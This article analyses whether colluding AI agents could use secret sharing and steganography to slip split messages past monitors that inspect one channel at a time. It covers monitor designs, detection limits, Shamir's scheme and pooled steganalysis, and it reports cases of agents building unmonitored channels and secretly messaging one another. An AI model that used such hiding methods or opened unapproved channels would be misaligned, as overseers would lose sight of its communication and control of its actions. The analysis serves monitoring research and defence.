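# Can colluding AI agents split hidden messages so that no single monitor detects them?

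## Agents, channels and what a monitor can see

An AI agent is a model that acts over many steps, using tools and sending messages. Companies increasingly run agents in groups, where one plans, several others fetch data or write text, and a last one combines their work. To catch misbehaviour, operators attach a monitor, which is a person or program that inspects the agents' activity and can raise an alarm. Many monitors inspect one message or one step at a time.

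*When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a case that defeats such a monitor. Three agents each send a routine-looking report. The monitor checks each report separately, finds nothing wrong and lets it through. A fourth agent then joins the texts into a working program that steals login credentials. Each check is correct, because the reports become harmful only when combined, after the monitor has finished checking.

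In this case an outside attacker wrote the three pieces and the agents passed them on. Agents might also split a message themselves. That would be collusion, meaning that two or more agents coordinate towards an end their operators did not approve. A cryptographic method called secret sharing, which Adi Shamir introduced in 1979, would suit this purpose. It splits a secret into parts, called shares, so that only a large enough set of them reveals it. Whether agents could use this method to get a message past each individual check involves three separate questions, which are easy to confuse.

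A monitor that holds too few shares of a split message learns nothing about the message's content, however much computing power it has.

A monitor can notice one part of a split message even if it can't read it. A report on office supplies that ends in forty random characters reveals nothing about the secret, but most readers would notice the characters. In *On The Limits of Steganography*, Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) distinguish cryptography, which conceals a message's content, from steganography, which conceals that a message exists, usually inside ordinary-looking content called the cover. They point out that enciphered traffic between a soldier and a hostile government has obvious implications even if nobody can decipher it. A monitor can also miss a hidden message in text it can read. In Hu and Wang's case, the monitor could read every word of the three reports but had no reason to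 connect them.

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) gives a simple reason why agents might collude secretly. Suppose an agent's objective is the sum of two terms, *g* for success at its main task and *h* for keeping to the rules. If colluding raises *g*, and *h* falls only when an overseer catches the collusion, then agents that collude undetected score higher than agents that work honestly or collude openly. The argument doesn't assume any intent to deceive. It shows that agents can have an incentive to collude secretly, but experiments and incident reports are needed to show what they actually do.

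### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, posed the classic version of the puzzle in 1983. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. Their only way to communicate is through the warden, who reads every message and forwards only those that look harmless. In Anderson and Petitcolas's retelling, the warden knows the hiding method, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. The prisoners' only advantage is then a shared key, which is secret information that the warden lacks.

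According to Anderson and Petitcolas, Simmons used the story to interest academics in a problem that was then classified, verifying nuclear arms treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's facilities that would report, for example, the number of missiles but not their locations. The host country therefore had to be sure that the sensor sent nothing extra.

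A monitor that reads every transmission may still miss hidden information. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) shows this with a one-bit example. Suppose that each message can be encrypted with either of two secret keys, and that both encrypted forms decrypt to the same text. The monitor decrypts the message, finds the agreed text and is satisfied. The receiver knows both keys and can work out which one the sender used. If the first key stands for 0 and the second for 1, the choice of key carries a bit that the monitor never sees, even though the text itself contains nothing hidden. Ordinary language gives a sender many more choices, because any routine report can be worded in many acceptable ways.

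Motwani and colleagues applied the problem to AI, replacing the prisoners with agents, the letters with channels and the warden with a monitor. A channel is any route by which one agent's output can reach another, such as a message, a shared file or a tool call. The monitor may be software, a human or a combination of the two.

Simmons's analogy fits AI monitoring only loosely in places. His warden reads all of the prisoners' messages, while many AI monitors see only some of what agents send. The warden also controls the only route between the cells, whereas agents may find routes that their operator does not know about. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents exploited a software flaw to build unmonitored channels and then coordinated attacks on outside parties. A warden can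 reasonably assume that prisoners want to escape, but an operator has to expect nearly all traffic to be innocent, so false alarms are a bigger problem for the operator. However, a company that runs its own models has one advantage over the warden, because it can record what happens inside them.

### What the monitor has in front of it

How much a monitor can see is its view. Five views recur in the research.

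| View | What the monitor sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One message | A single message, tool output or step | How that item fits with any other |
| One agent's whole record | Everything one agent did, sometimes with its written reasoning | What the other agents sent |
| All channels together | Every message between the agents | The private information behind each message |
| The assembled result | The object that the last agent builds from the parts | The meaning, if the object is still in code |
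| Internal activations | The numbers inside a model as it writes | Agents that run on somebody else's computers |

A monitor with either of the first two views is a local monitor, which judges one message, step or agent at a time. A cross-channel monitor combines evidence from several messages, agents or accounts. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reads long records and, according to Tarre (2026) in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, analyses both the agents' tool use and their internal reasoning. But a long record of one agent can still leave out the part of a plan that another agent holds.

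Seeing all channels is hard because the agents may belong to different owners. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) studies a monitor that gets some of the messages and tool calls, plus their timing, but has no access to the private prompts or internals of agents that other parties run.

A monitor that sees every message can still fail to detect hidden information. In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) consider an assistant that can read private files and sends short messages to an outside agent. Their monitor sees every message and knows exactly how often an honest assistant would send each one, but it does not know which private record lay behind a given message. They prove that two assistants can then produce identical traffic even if one picks a detail of its wording at random and the other uses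 that detail to pass on a private fact, so no test on the messages can tell the two assistants apart.

The assembled result seems the obvious thing to inspect because the harm appears there. Hu and Wang distinguish a monitor that sees only the joined text from one that also sees it decoded. A monitor that has all the pieces in an unfamiliar code may detect no more than one that sees each piece separately.

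A monitor can also read agents' internal activations with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on those activations, for example to tell lying from honesty. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026), a committee of agents debates for four rounds and then votes, and some members may have secret instructions to push a particular option. In each round, the monitor receives every agent's public message and the activations behind it. It has no access to the secret instructions, the colluders' private messages or the number of colluders, which may be zero. Rose and colleagues likewise give each agent its own probe, then combine the scores into one verdict on the group.

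### Watching and intervening

A passive monitor only watches messages, while an active one can also alter, insert or block them. Simmons's warden planned to be active from the start, since he hoped to deceive the prisoners with a forged message. Anderson and Petitcolas describe a real forgery from 1586, when the English secret police broke the cipher of Mary Queen of Scots and added to one of her letters a postscript asking for the names of six conspirators. They also mention a wartime-style case in which a postal censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" Since the change had kept the meaning, the reply suggested that the exact word had mattered.

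The AI monitors that Motwani and colleagues class as active can inject messages into a channel, and the most powerful can change an agent's internal state. Hu and Wang reserve the word "monitor" for a system that only scores, and they use "gate" for one that can stop an action before it happens.

The monitoring that AI companies have described using is mostly passive. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes the usual arrangement, in which a separate AI model reviews transcripts after the agents have acted and people then look at whatever it flags. This can uncover a leak only after it has happened, though it can help prevent the next one. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) describes another method, which edits messages as a censor would, but in stored logs rather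 than live traffic. It then replays them to see whether an agent reacts to the exact wording more than an outsider in the same role would.

### Measuring a monitor

The false-alarm rate is the fraction of innocent cases that a monitor flags. At a rate of 1%, a monitor that checks 10,000 innocent messages raises 100 false alarms. If it also checks five messages from colluding agents and catches all five, about 95% of its alarms are still false. The rate also depends on whether a case is a single message or a whole conversation. If a local monitor flags 1% of innocent messages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an innocent conversation of 100 messages is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Mohsin and Rahman count whole conversations and mainly allow a false-alarm rate of 1%, while Hu and Wang mostly allow 5%, so the catch rates in the two papers are not directly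 comparable.

AUROC measures how well a monitor ranks cases by suspicion. It is the probability that a randomly chosen guilty case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two guilty cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two innocent ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the guilty case scores higher in three of the four guilty-innocent pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless. If it rates two of 100 innocent cases as more suspicious than every guilty case, and the other 98 as less suspicious than every guilty case, its AUROC is 0.98. But an operator who tolerates only one false alarm per 100 innocent cases has to set the threshold above at least one of those two. The threshold is then also above every guilty case, so the monitor catches none of them.

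A monitor's score also depends on how many messages it sees together. Pandey and colleagues had a small language model leak one private bit by choosing among its own candidate replies. A monitor that knew the selection rule reached an AUROC of 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 on sixteen messages together. General-purpose monitors, which did not know the rule, stayed near chance.

Total variation distance describes the traffic itself, before anyone builds a monitor. It is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to the same event. If honest agents sign off with "Regards" in 50% of reports and "Thanks" in the rest, and colluding agents use "Regards" in 60%, the distance between the two groups' sign-offs is 0.1. Hu and Wang prove that this number limits every monitor that sees only one such observation:

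catch rate − false-alarm rate ≤ total variation distance

So a monitor that sees only the sign-off and accepts 1% false alarms catches at most 11% of the colluding reports. Flagging a particular observation widens the gap between the detection rate and the false alarm rate by at most how much more probable that observation is from a colluding agent than from an honest one. The sum of all the positive differences is the total variation distance, so the gap can't exceed that distance, whichever classifier the monitor uses.

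Seeing more of the messages can help a monitor because it changes the distance. Pandey and colleagues give an example with two messages of one bit each. An honest sender flips a fair coin for each message, while another sender flips once and sends the same result twice. The senders look identical to a monitor that sees only one message, so the distance is 0. A monitor that sees both messages finds them equal half the time from the honest sender and every time from the other, so the distance is 0.5.

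### What proofs, experiments and observation can establish

A proof covers every monitor with a given view, including those that nobody has built, but only where its assumptions hold. Hu and Wang's bound does not establish how small the distance is for real agents, and they did not estimate it directly. In an experiment, researchers know which agents are colluding, so they can measure how particular models and monitors perform, though they may measure the wrong thing. Mohsin and Rahman, for example, found that a rule that used only the agents' votes reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. Observation can show what agents do when no experimenter has told them to collude. Santos Paulo (2026), in *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom*, reports that OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation during a July 2026 test of their hacking skills exchanged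 more than 70,000 messages in a week. An incident like this shows that agents sometimes open a channel that nobody approved, but not how often, because cases that went unnoticed are not counted.

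## What secret sharing guarantees and what it costs

Proofs largely settle whether a monitor can read a split message. The central proof is in Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979), which begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's scheme instead uses arithmetic to turn a secret number into *n* shares, any *t* of which reveal it, where *t* is the threshold. Shamir suggested that a company could use the scheme to require three executives to approve each cheque. Each executive would carry a card with one share of the signing key, so a dishonest executive would need two accomplices to forge a signature.

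George Blakley found a geometric scheme in the same year. With a threshold of 2, the secret is one coordinate of a point on a flat surface, and each share is a line through that point. Any two of the lines cross at the point and reveal the secret, but one line alone does not determine the coordinate. With a threshold of 3, the shares are planes in three-dimensional space. Describing a line or a plane takes several numbers, so Blakley's shares are longer than Shamir's, which are one number each.

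### Shamir's scheme by hand

In Shamir's scheme with a threshold of 2, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on that line. It takes two points to determine the line. A threshold of 3 uses a parabola instead, and in general a threshold of *t* uses a polynomial of degree *t* − 1 with random coefficients.

The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which means that only the remainder after division by that prime counts. Take the prime 11, the secret 7 and a randomly chosen slope of 4, so that f(x) = 7 + 4x. The first three shares are:

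- f(1) = 11, which leaves a remainder of 0
- f(2) = 15, which leaves a remainder of 4
- f(3) = 19, which leaves a remainder of 8

Suppose three agents each send one share and the receiver gets only the first and the third. The line rises by 8 over two steps, so its slope is 4. Going back one step from f(1) gives f(0) = 0 − 4 = −4, which is the same as 7 modulo 11, so the receiver recovers the secret, 7.

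A monitor that sees only the second share knows that the secret plus twice the slope leaves a remainder of 4. Every possible secret satisfies this with exactly one slope:

| Possible secret | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope that fits | 2 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 8 |

The sender was equally likely to choose any of the eleven slopes, so the share gives the monitor no reason to prefer one secret over another. Shamir's proof applies the same argument to any threshold *t*. Given *t* − 1 shares, exactly one polynomial fits each possible secret, and all of these polynomials are equally likely.

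The proof depends on both the remainders and the random slope. Without remainders, the second share would be 15, and since twice a whole-number slope is always even, the monitor could conclude that the secret is odd. The slope has to come from a proper source of randomness. If agents chose it by habit, using 4 half of the time and splitting the other half equally among the other ten slopes, the second share would raise the probability that the secret is 7 from 1 in 11 to 1 in 2.

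### What the guarantee covers

Nielsen and Simkin, in *Lower Bounds for Leakage-Resilient Secret Sharing* (2020), state the guarantee exactly. Any set of fewer than *t* shares has the same probability distribution whichever secret was shared (a total variation distance of 0). Seeing those shares should therefore not change what a monitor believes about the secret. If it already knew that the secret was one of two passwords, the shares would not help it tell which one.

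This is why extra computing power doesn't help. A monitor with an encrypted message could in principle try every key until readable text appeared. With too few shares, the same search turns up every possible secret, and each is exactly as likely to be the real one as it was before the monitor saw the shares.

A monitor that sees too few shares to reconstruct the secret can't tell which secret was split. It might be able to tell a share from an ordinary message, though, so colluding agents would still need to hide their shares in ordinary text.

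The protection ends at the threshold of *t* shares, because basic secret sharing uses no shared key and anyone with *t* shares, including the monitor, can do the receiver's calculation. The monitor must first work out which parts of which messages are shares, each share's position on the line, and the prime. It must also match shares from the same split. Shamir pointed out that the owner of a secret can issue new shares from a fresh polynomial, and that old and new shares do not combine.

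A monitor that sees only some of the traffic is less likely to recover the secret if the threshold is high. Suppose that agents send five shares in separate messages and the monitor collects each message with a probability of one half. It gets enough shares only 1 time in 32 if the threshold is 5, but half of the time if the threshold is 3. A high threshold also makes the secret easier to block. An operator can prevent recovery by blocking one message if the threshold is 5, but has to block three if it is 3. For a threshold of *t*, Shamir recommended issuing 2*t* − 1 shares so that the owner can lose *t* − 1 of them and still recover the secret.

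### The cost in volume

Perfect secrecy requires each share to be at least as long as the secret. *Threshold Secret Sharing*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Maryland, proves this by counting. Suppose the secret is 8 bits long, with 256 possible values, and one share is only 7 bits long. A monitor that holds *t* − 1 other shares can try all 128 values of the short share and run the recovery procedure on each. The true secret must be among the results, and there are at most 128 of them, so the monitor has ruled out at least half of the possible secrets. Perfect secrecy forbids this. *Optimal Computational Secret Sharing* (2025) traces the result to Karnin and colleagues.

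Shamir's scheme meets this limit because each share is the same size as the secret. For example, a secret modulo 11 produces shares modulo 11. The *n* shares together are still *n* times the size of the secret, so five agents splitting a 2,000-character message have to send 10,000 characters in total. Compression can't reduce this, because each share is a string of random numbers.

Very short secrets require even more data in proportion to their length. Shamir's scheme needs a prime larger than the number of shares, so 100 agents who split a single yes-or-no answer would need a prime of at least 101. Each share would take 7 bits, and the group would send 700 bits to convey one bit. This extra overhead disappears for longer secrets. Shamir noted that a 16-bit prime is enough for about 64,000 shares, and that the owner can cut a long secret into blocks and share each block separately.

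Krawczyk, in *Secret Sharing Made Short* (1993), showed that shares can be much shorter if they only have to withstand an observer with limited computing power. The sender encrypts the message with a random key and cuts the encrypted text into *n* fragments, any *t* of which are enough to rebuild it. Each fragment is 1/*t* as long as the message. The sender then splits the key, which is short, with a perfect scheme such as Shamir's. Each agent gets one fragment and one share of the key, so the length of a share is:

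(length of message ÷ *t*) + length of key

With Krawczyk's method and a 32-byte key, a 10,000-byte document split among five agents who must all take part gives shares of 2,032 bytes each. The group sends 10,160 bytes in total, compared with 50,000 under a perfect scheme. The method saves nothing on short secrets. A 20-byte password would need shares of 4 + 32 = 36 bytes, each longer than the password. The method would therefore help agents move documents or code, but not passwords.

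In exchange, the secrecy now depends on the monitor's limited computing power. A monitor with four of the five shares has most of the encrypted text and could in theory test every key. For a 32-byte key, that means up to 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far more than any computer could make. In practice, the weaker guarantee is therefore nearly as good as the perfect one, unless the cipher has a flaw.

### What a cross-channel monitor gains

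By reading one more message, a monitor can go from knowing nothing about a secret to knowing all of it. Bogdanov, Ishai and colleagues (2016) studied this jump in general terms in *Bounded Indistinguishability and the Complexity of Recovering Secrets*. They call two distributions over strings of *n* symbols *k*-wise indistinguishable if any *k* of the symbols have the same distribution in both cases. The symbols could be messages from *n* agents, and the two distributions could come from two different secrets.

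Suppose three agents send one bit each. To convey a 0, they pick at random from 000, 011, 101 and 110, which have an even number of ones. To convey a 1, they pick at random from 001, 010, 100 and 111, which have an odd number. In both cases, any two of the three bits are equally likely to be 00, 01, 10 or 11. The total variation distance between the two cases is therefore 0 for a monitor that sees two bits and 1 for a monitor that sees all three.

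The monitor also needs the right test. Suppose it has every bit but only checks whether any of them is a one. With three bits, the check comes out positive three quarters of the time when the hidden bit is 0 and every time when it is 1, so it gives some information. With ten bits, the gap between the two cases shrinks to 1/512. A monitor that checks whether the number of ones is odd is always right, however many bits there are.

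A cross-channel monitor can detect some other schemes with a simple count. For example, agents could send ten messages that each contain an exclamation mark with probability one half. To convey a 0, they put the mark in all ten or in none, and to convey a 1, they put it in exactly five. A local monitor sees a mark with probability one half whichever bit is sent, but a cross-channel monitor that counts the marks always finds zero, five or ten.

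Bogdanov and colleagues worked out which tests can tell *k*-wise indistinguishable distributions apart when the symbols are bits. A polynomial of degree *k* is a sum of terms that each involve at most *k* of the bits. Each term has the same average under two *k*-wise indistinguishable distributions, so the whole polynomial does too. A test that is close to such a polynomial must then have nearly the same average under both distributions, so it can't tell them apart. Conversely, if no polynomial of degree *k* is close to a test, that test can separate some pair of *k*-wise indistinguishable distributions.

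Checking whether any bit is a one can defeat some secret-sharing schemes in which sets of up to roughly √*n* bits reveal nothing, and a majority vote can defeat some in which even a fixed fraction of all the bits reveals nothing. But these results show only that such schemes exist. Agents that used a standard scheme would be better protected, because recovering a secret from Shamir's shares, or from the odd-or-even scheme, requires a sum over all the shares involved, which very simple circuits cannot compute.

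*Bounded Indistinguishability for Simple Sources* (Bogdanov, Dinesh and colleagues, 2022) quantifies this for schemes that produce their bits by linear operations, such as the odd-or-even scheme. If no set of 11 bits reveals anything about the secret, then checking whether any bit is a one separates two secrets by at most about 0.1%. So a cross-channel monitor can't rely on adding up how odd each message looks, and has to attempt the reconstruction itself to read a well-split message.

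Spare shares make that easier. The numbers 0, 4 and 8 in the worked example lie on a line, which three random numbers modulo 11 would do only 1 time in 11. With a 128-bit prime, a chance fit is practically impossible, so a monitor with one share more than the threshold can tell that the numbers are shares even if it can't interpret the secret. If the scheme needs every share, there is no spare, and the monitor has to judge whether the reconstructed text makes sense.

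The search can still be long. Suppose the threshold is 2, 100 messages each contain one number that might be a share, and the monitor knows which position each number would have. To search by brute force, the monitor has to test 161,700 sets of three. If the prime is only 101, about 1,600 of those sets will fit a line by chance, so short secrets produce many false alarms. With a threshold of 4, the monitor has to test about 75 million sets of five, and with a threshold of 9, about 17 trillion sets of ten.

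### When local monitors send only summaries

An operator may not want to pool whole messages, for example because they contain private data. Each local monitor could instead read its own channel in full and send a few bits, such as a suspicion score, to a central monitor.

Cryptographers study the same arrangement as a form of attack called local leakage. Their usual example is a spy who learns a little about every share from the running time or power use of the devices that hold them. Benhamouda, Degwekar, Ishai and Rabin formalised the problem in 2018, according to Nguyen's *Local Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing* (2026). Here the monitor is in the spy's position, so a successful attack could serve as a monitor design, and a proof that a scheme resists leakage limits what the monitor can detect. The guarantee of perfect secrecy does not apply, because the central monitor gets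 some information about all *n* shares.

How much a central monitor can learn from parts of the shares depends on the type of arithmetic used to split the secret. Suppose agents split the secret 7, which is 0111 in binary, into 0101, 0011 and 0001, so that each digit of the secret is 1 when an odd number of shares have a 1 in that place. Each local monitor sends only the last digit of its share. The central monitor receives three ones, an odd number, and correctly concludes that the secret ends in 1.

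Venkatesan Guruswami and Mary Wootters found a much stronger version of this in 2016, while studying how to repair lost data. For Shamir's scheme over binary fields, where addition works digit by digit as in the last example, one bit from each share can reveal the entire secret. *On the Leakage of Massey Secret Sharing Schemes under Linear Computations* (2026) restates that this works when there are as many shares as the field permits (255 for 8-bit shares) and the threshold is low enough. Each local monitor computes one bit from its share by a linear rule, and the central monitor adds those same bits together in several combinations, each revealing another piece of the secret.

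The trick fails with remainders modulo an odd prime. Suppose that agents split the secret 7 into 3, 5 and 10, which add up to 18, or 7 modulo 11. The last binary digits of the three numbers are 1, 1 and 0, which add up to an even number, although the secret is odd. The mismatch arises because subtracting 11 from 18 turns an even number into an odd one. The central monitor can't tell from the last digits how many times 11 has to be subtracted.

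This protection extends to every possible one-bit summary if the threshold is high enough. In 2018 the proof required a threshold of at least 0.907*n*. Later papers lowered this to 0.668*n* and then 0.56*n*. In October 2026 Nguyen lowered it to just below 0.5*n*, as did Sun and Wootters (2026) independently in *Improved Local Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing*. A month later, *An Explicit Below Half Threshold Bound for the Local Leakage Resilience* (Zhang, Wang and Kong, 2026) reached 0.489*n*. For thresholds above 0.489*n*, the total variation distance between the summaries for any two secrets shrinks exponentially as the number of shares grows. Benhamouda and colleagues conjectured that the same holds when the threshold is any fixed fraction of *n*, but this remains unproved for lower fractions such as one third.

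One-bit summaries do expose the secret when the threshold is a small enough part of *n*, which Nielsen and Simkin proved for thresholds of up to about *n*/log *n*. In their method, each local monitor gives every possible share value a random label of 0 or 1 and reports the label of the share it sees. The central monitor then searches for all secrets consistent with the reports. If the worked example is extended to ten shares, 110 lines modulo 11 have a secret other than 7, and each differs from the true line in at least nine shares. The chance that a given wrong line matches all ten labels is at most 1 in 512, so the chance that any of them does is at most 110/512, or about 21%. Ten bits therefore identify the secret at least 78% of the time. For larger numbers the search may be too slow, although Nielsen and Simkin also found a fast method for a threshold of 2.

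The proofs of resistance hold only when *n* is large enough, and groups of AI agents may be small. *Towards Breaking the Half-Barrier of Local Leakage-resilient Shamir’s Secret Sharing* (Nguyen, 2024) lists a known one-bit method for telling two secrets apart with an advantage of ½ × (2/π)ᵗ, where *t* is the threshold. The advantage is about 0.20 for a threshold of 2, 0.05 for a threshold of 5 and 0.005 for a threshold of 10. A central monitor could therefore learn something from a pair of agents, but very little from ten agents who must all take part.

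*Scale, Round, Break* (Boudgoust and Simkin, 2026) showed that slightly longer summaries, of about log₂ *t* bits per share plus a constant, are enough to break any scheme that recovers the secret by a linear formula, however large the numbers are. The method resembles rounding on a clock face. Suppose five shares are times that add up to the secret, which is either 12 o'clock or 6 o'clock. Each local monitor rounds its share to the nearest hour, which takes four bits to send. Each rounding error is at most half an hour, so the total is off by at most two and a half hours, and the central monitor can always tell 12 from 6. For Shamir's scheme, each local monitor first multiplies its share by a known factor. In the worked example, the secret is 2 × f(1) − f(2), so the factors are 2 and −1.

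This method reveals roughly where the secret lies, so it can distinguish two secrets that are far apart but can't recover a long password. Nguyen (2026) proved that the number of bits is close to the minimum, since Shamir's scheme withstands summaries of up to a small multiple of log₂ *n* bits when the threshold is more than half the shares. The multiple is so small that, at a threshold of three quarters of the shares, Nguyen's formula covers one-bit summaries only when there are at least 2⁹⁶ shares. The proof therefore has no practical bearing on groups of agents of realistic size, for which the attack is more informative.

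All of these methods assume that the local monitors know the scheme, have found the shares and compute a summary designed for the purpose. Nguyen proved that if the threshold is any fixed fraction of a large number of shares, almost all possible summaries of a given length reveal next to nothing, even when that length is a constant fraction of the length of a share. A general suspicion score is not a random choice among these summaries, but it is not based on the scheme's arithmetic either.

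Mistakes by the local monitors also accumulate. *Bounds on the Statistical Leakage-Resilience of Shamir's Secret Sharing* (2024) proves that noisy summaries of the shares reveal less about the secret than they reveal in total about the individual shares. For binary schemes that need every share, the information they reveal about each bit of the secret falls exponentially with the number of shares. In the odd-or-even scheme, guessing would be right 50% of the time. If each local monitor reads its bit correctly 90% of the time, the central monitor gets the secret right 82% of the time with two agents, 66% with five and 55% with ten.

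## Why an unreadable share can still be noticed

A monitor has to find the shares before it can combine them, and nothing in secret sharing makes them hard to find. Shamir's scheme guarantees only that a monitor with too few shares can't tell one possible secret from another. To detect collusion, the monitor instead has to distinguish the messages of colluding agents from those of honest agents.

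A bare share usually stands out in that comparison because it looks like random digits. A 40-bit share, for example, is a random-looking number of about twelve digits, and ordinary reports and plans contain few of those. Coding agents do exchange some random-looking strings, such as hashes, which are fingerprints that a program computes from a file. But an operator can recompute a hash from the file and check that it matches.

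Agents that want to go unnoticed therefore need steganography as well as secret sharing. Even then, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) points out, a detector only has to decide whether a text contains a hidden message, not extract it.

### Measuring how well a message is hidden

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the monitor's task as a choice between two hypotheses, that a message is innocent or that it has a secret part. How hard the choice is depends on the relative entropy between the two kinds of message:

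D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(m) × log₂(P_C(m) ÷ P_S(m))

Here P_C(m) is the probability that an honest sender produces the message *m*, and P_S(m) is the probability that a sender who is hiding something produces it. The formula computes how many times likelier an honest sender is to produce each message, takes the logarithm of that ratio, and averages the logarithms over honest traffic to give a number of bits. A system is ε-secure if its relative entropy is below a chosen small number ε. It is perfectly secure if the relative entropy is zero, which happens only when the two distributions are identical.

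Suppose an agent behaves honestly in half of its messages and sends a bare share in the other half. Every honest-looking message is then half as likely from this agent as from an honest one, so every logarithm in the relative entropy D is log₂ 2 = 1, and D is 1 bit. A monitor that never raises a false alarm must miss at least a fraction 2⁻ᴰ of a guilty sender's messages. Here that fraction is one half, which corresponds to the messages in which the agent behaved honestly.

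Relative entropy has the advantage over total variation distance that it adds up across independent messages. In the earlier example, honest agents sign off with "Regards" in 50% of reports and colluding agents in 60%. The relative entropy is 0.029 bits for one report and 200 times as much, 5.9 bits, for 200 reports. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the best possible monitor catches 1.2% of colluding agents from a single sign-off and about 70% by counting the sign-offs in 200 reports from the same agent.

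### What perfect hiding requires

The relative entropy is zero only if a sender produces every possible message exactly as often as an honest sender would. If the monitor also sees when messages arrive, the timing has to match too.

*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (Ryabko and Ryabko, 2008) shows that, in simple cases, a sender can hide a message without changing the statistics of its output. Suppose an honest sender emits letters independently, always with the same probabilities. The pair *ab* is then as likely as *ba*, whatever those probabilities are. A sender who draws one *a* and one *b* can therefore use their order to encode a hidden bit. If the two letters are identical, the sender transmits them unchanged and hides nothing. The monitor sees the same mix of letters as it would from an honest sender.

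This works only if the hidden bits are as random as coin flips. If 90% of them were 0, *ab* would appear nine times as often as *ba*, and a monitor could notice. Real secrets such as passwords are not this random, so the sender normally encrypts them first with a shared key. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates Cachin's problem in this form, with a private key that the sender and receiver share beforehand. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* notes that such schemes need resources that only the two parties share.

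Hiding messages in human language is much harder than hiding them in sequences of independent letters. Ryabko and Ryabko proved that for some complicated sources of cover text, if a method hides an amount proportional to the cover's length, even the shortest full description of that method grows exponentially with that length. They thought natural language was likely to be such a source. But they had human writers in mind, and nobody can write down the probability that a person will choose a particular sentence. An AI model computes a probability for every possible next word as it writes, so a model sending hidden messages has far better information about its own covers.

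Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2026, cited in Pandey et al.) proved that two AI agents can in theory hold a hidden conversation that no observer with realistic computing power can distinguish from an ordinary one, even if the agents start without a shared key.

If agents can hide a message perfectly with a key, they need only one channel. The relative entropy on that channel is already zero, so splitting the message over four channels can't lower it. Splitting could still protect the content if a monitor later obtained the key for some of the channels, but it wouldn't make the message's presence harder to detect.

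Splitting does help in one case, because it can replace the key. Shares already look random, so by Ryabko and Ryabko's argument agents could in principle hide them perfectly without encrypting them. A monitor using the extraction method on one channel would get what looks like noise, whether the agent was colluding or honest. A monitor that extracted and combined the shares from every channel would get readable text from colluding agents and gibberish from honest ones. So in theory splitting can hide a message from any monitor that watches only one channel, but not from one that watches every channel and has the scheme.

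### How weak evidence adds up

Imperfect hiding leaves a small trace in each message. Ker (2006), in *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, asked what a monitor can do with many such traces. Ker's example is a suspect who has hidden a little data in each of many photographs on a computer. The police have a detector, but it makes mistakes, so running it on every photograph would raise many alarms even on an innocent person's computer. They have to combine the results into one verdict on the whole collection, which is called pooled detection.

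Ker assumed a detector that estimates what fraction of each picture's capacity is filled with hidden data. Each estimate has a random error, and the spread of these errors doesn't depend on how much data is hidden. If *N* pictures are filled to an average fraction *B*, the detector's estimates average around *B*. The random error in that average shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, as long as very large errors are rare enough. The strength of the evidence is therefore proportional to *B*√*N*.

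This leads to the square-root law. If the number of pictures rises a hundredfold, *B* has to fall tenfold to keep the risk of detection the same. The total hidden data, proportional to *N* × *B*, then grows only tenfold. Ker derived this pattern for particular pooling methods in 2006 and proved it more generally in 2007, for covers of equal capacity and detectors that meet certain conditions.

A tenfold gain assumes that the detector rarely makes very large errors. Ker's detector made them often enough to spoil simple averaging, because one such error can outweigh hundreds of good estimates. With the error pattern that Ker measured, the safe amount under the averaging formula grows about 17-fold when the number of pictures rises a hundredfold. Other ways of pooling avoid this problem, as does a detector that makes fewer very large errors.

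Ker tested the theory on 14,000 greyscale photographs from a stock-photo CD, with random data hidden in the finest brightness differences between pixels. Ker compared several ways of pooling the estimates. The simplest counted how many were above zero, and another took their average. A third, the likelihood-ratio test, compared how well the whole set fitted two explanations, one with hidden data and one without. Ker ran tens of millions of trials in all.

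The detector was of limited use on a single photograph. Even when pictures were filled to capacity, a threshold that caught half of those with hidden data also flagged about 1 innocent picture in 5,000, and much smaller amounts were far harder to detect. Pooling evidence from many pictures made those smaller amounts detectable. Detection was still poor for 10 pictures filled to 1%, 100 filled to 0.3% and 1,000 filled to 0.1%. These cases fit the square-root law well, since *B*√*N* is about 0.03 in all three. Beyond that point, adding a few more pictures sharply reduced the false-alarm rate.

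Averaging generally did better than counting. It also did equally well however the sender had distributed the data, which helps a monitor that doesn't know the distribution. The likelihood-ratio test looked likely to overtake averaging in large collections.

### A secret split four ways

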